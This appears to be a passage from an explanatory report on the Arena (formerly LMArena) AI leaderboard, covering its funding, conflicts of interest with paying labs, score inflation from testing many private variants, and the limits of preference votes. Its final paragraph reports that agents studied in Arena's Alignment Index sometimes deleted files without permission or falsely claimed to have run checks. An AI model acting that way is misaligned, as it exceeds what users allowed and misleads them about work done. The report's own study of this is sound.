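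LMArena said the first $100 million came in May from a group led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments. UC Investments manages money for the University of California, so the university where the project started has a financial interest in LMArena. That September, LMArena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. Customers get a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users, samples of the feedback it is based on and guaranteed delivery times.

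| Date | Investment | Company's valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | no paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | over $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

The first valuation is an estimate based on the company's January press release (LMArena, 2026), which described $1.7 billion as nearly triple the earlier figure. The company shortened its name to Arena later that month. In June its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. This figure projects recent sales over a full year, so Arena had not yet earned that much. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that customers pay by use and not by subscription. Sales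 could therefore fall quickly if a few large customers cut back.

Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). With the funding, Arena released an "Alignment Index", which goes beyond popularity and is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

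Arena's published lists of investors name venture funds, the university and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, but none of the laboratories at the top of the ranking. TechCrunch's *Equity podcast* (2026) was therefore not quite accurate when it asked how the founders could build a neutral benchmark if the companies they rank "are also their backers".

However, those laboratories are also customers, which is the more serious conflict. Felicis, the venture firm that co-led the January round, wrote that the world's leading model developers use the paid service. Sacra lists tests of unreleased models among the services Arena sells. If that is correct, a cap on private variants would now cost Arena money, which it would not have done when Singh and colleagues proposed one. Charging for tests could also reopen the question of equal access. LMArena promised flexible pricing for non-profit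 institutions and makers of open-weight models, but has not explained in its public policy which private tests are free.

Angelopoulos answers that selling rankings would destroy the company's value, according to a summary of an interview with him in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026). Customers pay for Arena's judgement because other people trust it, and they would have no reason to pay without that trust. LMArena also promised to rank every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The site's design offers some protection too, since voters don't know whose answers they are reading and a company cannot simply buy their votes.

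This is a good argument against crude corruption, and the paper did not accuse the operators of taking money for ranks. Its data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so that service cannot explain the inequalities the paper found. But the argument is weaker against small favours. Arena decides how often a model appears, when to retire it, how many variants a company may test and how much data the company gets back. It could favour a large customer in any of these decisions without changing any votes, and its reputation would suffer only if somebody noticed.

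Credit-rating agencies face a similar problem, because bond issuers pay for their ratings. Arena's position is better in one respect, since companies don't need to pay to have a public model ranked. Arena says it has also funded outside research on AI evaluation since February 2026, though researchers who depend on its money are not ideal auditors of its conduct. The complete voting record that LMArena promised in 2025 would be more useful. If Arena also disclosed its customers, outsiders could use the record to compare how often Arena shows models from paying and non-paying companies.

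## How far scores are inflated, and whether a higher score means a better model

Arena still lets companies withdraw unreleased variants, so it matters how much a company gains by testing many and publishing one. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points, and LMArena put it at 11. The estimates differ mainly because LMArena counted only luck in the votes, whose effect fades as new votes arrive, while Singh and colleagues also counted real, lasting differences between variants.

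### The best of many tries

Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model. One will usually score higher, because different visitors judge each copy against different opponents. If the company always publishes the higher score, that score is never below the first copy's and is often above it, so it is too high on average. With more copies, the top score will tend to be even more inflated.

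Variants usually differ in quality too. Singh and colleagues write each measured score as the family's average, plus a real difference, plus luck. Call the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the real differences s and that of the luck e. If both follow a bell curve, the best of N variants beats the family's average by about

gain = m(N) × √(s² + e²)

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. On average, s²/(s² + e²) of the gain is real and the rest is luck.

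Against evenly matched opponents, e is about 347/√n points after n votes, or just over 6 points after 3,000. The table uses the 3,000-vote figure and compares identical variants with variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 15 is only an illustration, because outsiders have never seen the scores of a large company's private variants.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain if they truly differ | Part of that gain that lasts |
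|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 21 |
| 27 | 13 | 33 | 28 |
| 50 | 14 | 37 | 31 |

If the 27 variants are identical, the whole 13-point gain from publishing the top scorer is luck. About half of it remains if Arena collects 3,000 new votes on the published variant and pools them with the old ones. If the variants differ, the gain is 33 points, but only about 5 of those are luck, because the top scorer is more likely to be a strong variant than a merely lucky one. The other 28 points come from real differences between the variants, so more votes will not remove them.

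Dropping the old votes would remove the luck faster than pooling. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested this idea on synthetic benchmarks by picking the winner on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The average error from selection fell to 0.06 percentage points. But the winner's score rested on less data, so its typical error was 1.64 points, compared with 1.97 with no correction and 1.55 with the best alternative. Arena would face the same trade-off, though a popular model soon collects enough new votes to make the added error small.

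### 100 points or 11

In the simulation that drew most attention, Singh and colleagues gave the variants an average true score of 1200 and found that the best of ten scored about 100 points above that average. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. The two results imply different spreads, about 65 points for the first and 27 for the second. In an appendix, they assume a spread of 20 points and report a gain of about 56 points for 50 variants, but they use an approximation that overestimates the gain, which is 47 points by the formula above.

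LMArena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that it determined the whole result. This is the best reason not to quote the 100 points as a finding about Chatbot Arena. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena also complained that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. This matters much less, because after thousands of votes the errors in Bradley–Terry scores roughly follow a bell curve.

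LMArena made its own estimate by simulating identical submissions, starting from real Arena data. It found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14 points, so LMArena's estimate is credible. But the simulated submissions were identical, while a company that tests 27 variants presumably expects them to differ. LMArena had also been publishing scores after only 2,000 votes, which would raise the formula's result to about 17 points.

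LMArena argues that testing helps companies find their best model. That is a reasonable defence of the scores, but it doesn't make the competition between companies fair. Suppose one company's variants average 1200, with a spread of 15 points, and it tests 27 of them. It can expect to publish a model whose score settles at about 1228. A rival whose variants average 1215 will usually rank lower if it tests only one. Arena's voters do prefer the first company's published model, so the table ranks the two models correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the first company generally builds better models.

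Variants of one model tend to resemble each other, which on some leaderboards limits how much picking the best-scoring one inflates the result. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that a score picked from 27 related variants can need only as much caution as one picked from 5 to 19 independent tries. Their calculation is mainly for fixed tests, where related models get many of the same questions right and wrong. Chatbot Arena's variants answer different questions from different visitors, so the chance errors in their scores are nearly independent even when the models are identical.

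Yang and Chen also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed tests. They found 391 too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants. One first-place lead was large enough to remain convincing if someone had tested 13 to 17 moderately similar hidden variants, but not if they had tested 27.

Small gains matter on Arena too, because the top models' scores are close together. In the first week of September 2026, the leading text model had 1507 points and all of the top ten had at least 1492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. The model in eighth place had a preliminary score of 1494. Another 11 points would have tied it for second, so the gain that LMArena called minimal can move a new model up six places. Such a gain matters much less for established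 models. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had over 27,000 votes, so a lucky 13-point gain from its first 3,000 votes would have shrunk to between one and two points.

### Cohere's test on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Chatbot Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

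LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, with margins of about 20 points either way for the lower score and 27 for the higher. It was right that the scores do not differ significantly. With margins that wide, identical copies would score at least 17 points apart about one time in three. But the researchers already knew the copies were identical, and were arguing that a company could publish whichever one happened to score higher. LMArena's margins imply that two such copies will differ by about 14 points on average.

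The researchers then entered two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which had done well on different tasks in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the margins of error were similar to the smaller model's, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in forty, so the difference is probably real, but only just significant. Taken at face value, it suggests a spread of around 30 points between variants, twice the figure in the table above and half the spread required for the 100-point simulation. However, one pair is weak evidence, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as extremes.

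### Training on Arena's questions

Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions. To measure how much a model improves by learning from them, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each version for the same number of steps but varied the share of data from Chatbot Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

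The researchers tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions taken from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
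| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely quoted 112% is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 26 percentage points. MMLU scores fell slightly, but without a steady trend.

LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so its results are not reliable evidence about the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena, which shows that the two generally rank models alike. But the correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, because such a model could learn habits that an AI judge rates higher than people do.

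AI judges also make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared their verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena and found biased win rates for all six models it examined. Uncorrected verdicts could change the models' order. Correcting the judge with human votes on a tenth of the data brought the bias close to zero. In Cohere's experiment, a bias that affected all three versions equally would matter little, but a judge that favored Arena-style answers would exaggerate the gain.

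Singh and colleagues partly accepted the objection. In the first version of the paper they reported a 112% gain "on the arena distribution", while in the second they describe it as a gain on ArenaHard. Their slides for the NeurIPS conference mention an "overfitting risk", meaning that a model may get better at Arena's questions without getting better in general. The true benefit could still be larger than the experiment found, because the researchers did little to optimise the training and believe some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data as the experiment used.

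Arena has since reported more direct evidence. It trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes, along with scores based on explicit criteria, and the model rose to second place in Arena's live ranking of image generators. The test didn't involve a chatbot, and the criteria may have contributed to the rise, but the result strongly suggests that Arena's data can help a model climb Arena's ranking.

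Whether this is a problem depends on what one wants from the ranking. According to The Decoder, LMArena told critics that if the data helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." A company building a general chatbot might well agree. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model is a better chatbot, because it tests factual knowledge, and a model can become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. But the experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style questions without gaining knowledge, so a higher Arena score is poor evidence that a model knows more.

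### What voters can judge

Even without private testing, the order at the top can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most affected the rankings. Removing two put a different model in first place, and removing three changed the top five. In a separate set with 3,355 comparisons, the researchers had to remove 92 to change the leader.

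This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two rivals for first place were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart, and the search picked out the most damaging votes, which would hardly ever go missing by chance. It is reasonable to conclude that the two models were practically tied. More worryingly, the study also found rankings in which the usual margins of error indicated a single leader, yet removing a small fraction of the votes ended its sole lead. Several research groups have also shown that organised voters could manipulate the ranking.

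Additional honest votes would make the scores more precise, but they would not change what visitors ask or notice. Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena limited questions to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and that its visitors lean towards software developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Such a sample would probably give little guidance to a company choosing a model to review contracts.

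Most visitors also vote after a single answer. They can tell whether it is clear, pleasant and apparently complete, but they often can't check whether it is true. Style control showed that length and formatting win votes. The effect of flattery is harder to isolate, because an answer that praises the visitor's idea may also be right about it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance in long and consequential tasks. The argument relies largely on Singh and colleagues' findings and goes somewhat too far, since people with simple questions can often recognise a good answer. It is more convincing for work that takes hours and can fail in ways the user doesn't see.

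The September 2026 table suggests that votes no longer separate the strongest models well. Claude Fable 5 scored 1507 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505, each with a margin of error of four or five points, although Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5. A two-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.3%. In the code ranking, the older model was one point ahead. The newer model's advantages may seldom show in the tasks that visitors set, or voters may not notice them, and it's impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

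Arena responded to part of this problem in July 2026 by launching a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as human preference. The decision to measure accuracy separately suggests that votes alone don't capture it.

### How people use Arena in late 2026

Companies still use the ranking and evidently still want to know what users prefer. Constantin said in June 2026 that every major lab used it, and in the first week of September new models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu entered its tables.

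The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis doesn't use Arena scores in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists tests such as Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions. Companies can train for fixed tests too, and any selection of nine reflects its makers' priorities, but a model can't pass these tests just by sounding right.

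Arena now measures more than votes between two answers. Its Agent Arena follows people who use AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for jobs such as programming and financial analysis. Arena explained at the launch that it combines several signals from these sessions to estimate each model's net improvement, meaning how much choosing that model changes the results. In November 2026 Arena revised the signals and introduced an Agent Arena Index. Because the tasks come from users' own work, Agent Arena tests usefulness more directly than a vote on a single reply does. But it is harder for outsiders to check, since the result depends on which signals Arena counts.

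The Alignment Index of October 2026 measures how agents behave while they work. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found that newer generations generally behaved better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks. In an ordinary battle, visitors could easily vote for a model that made such a claim, because they see only its reassuring answer.
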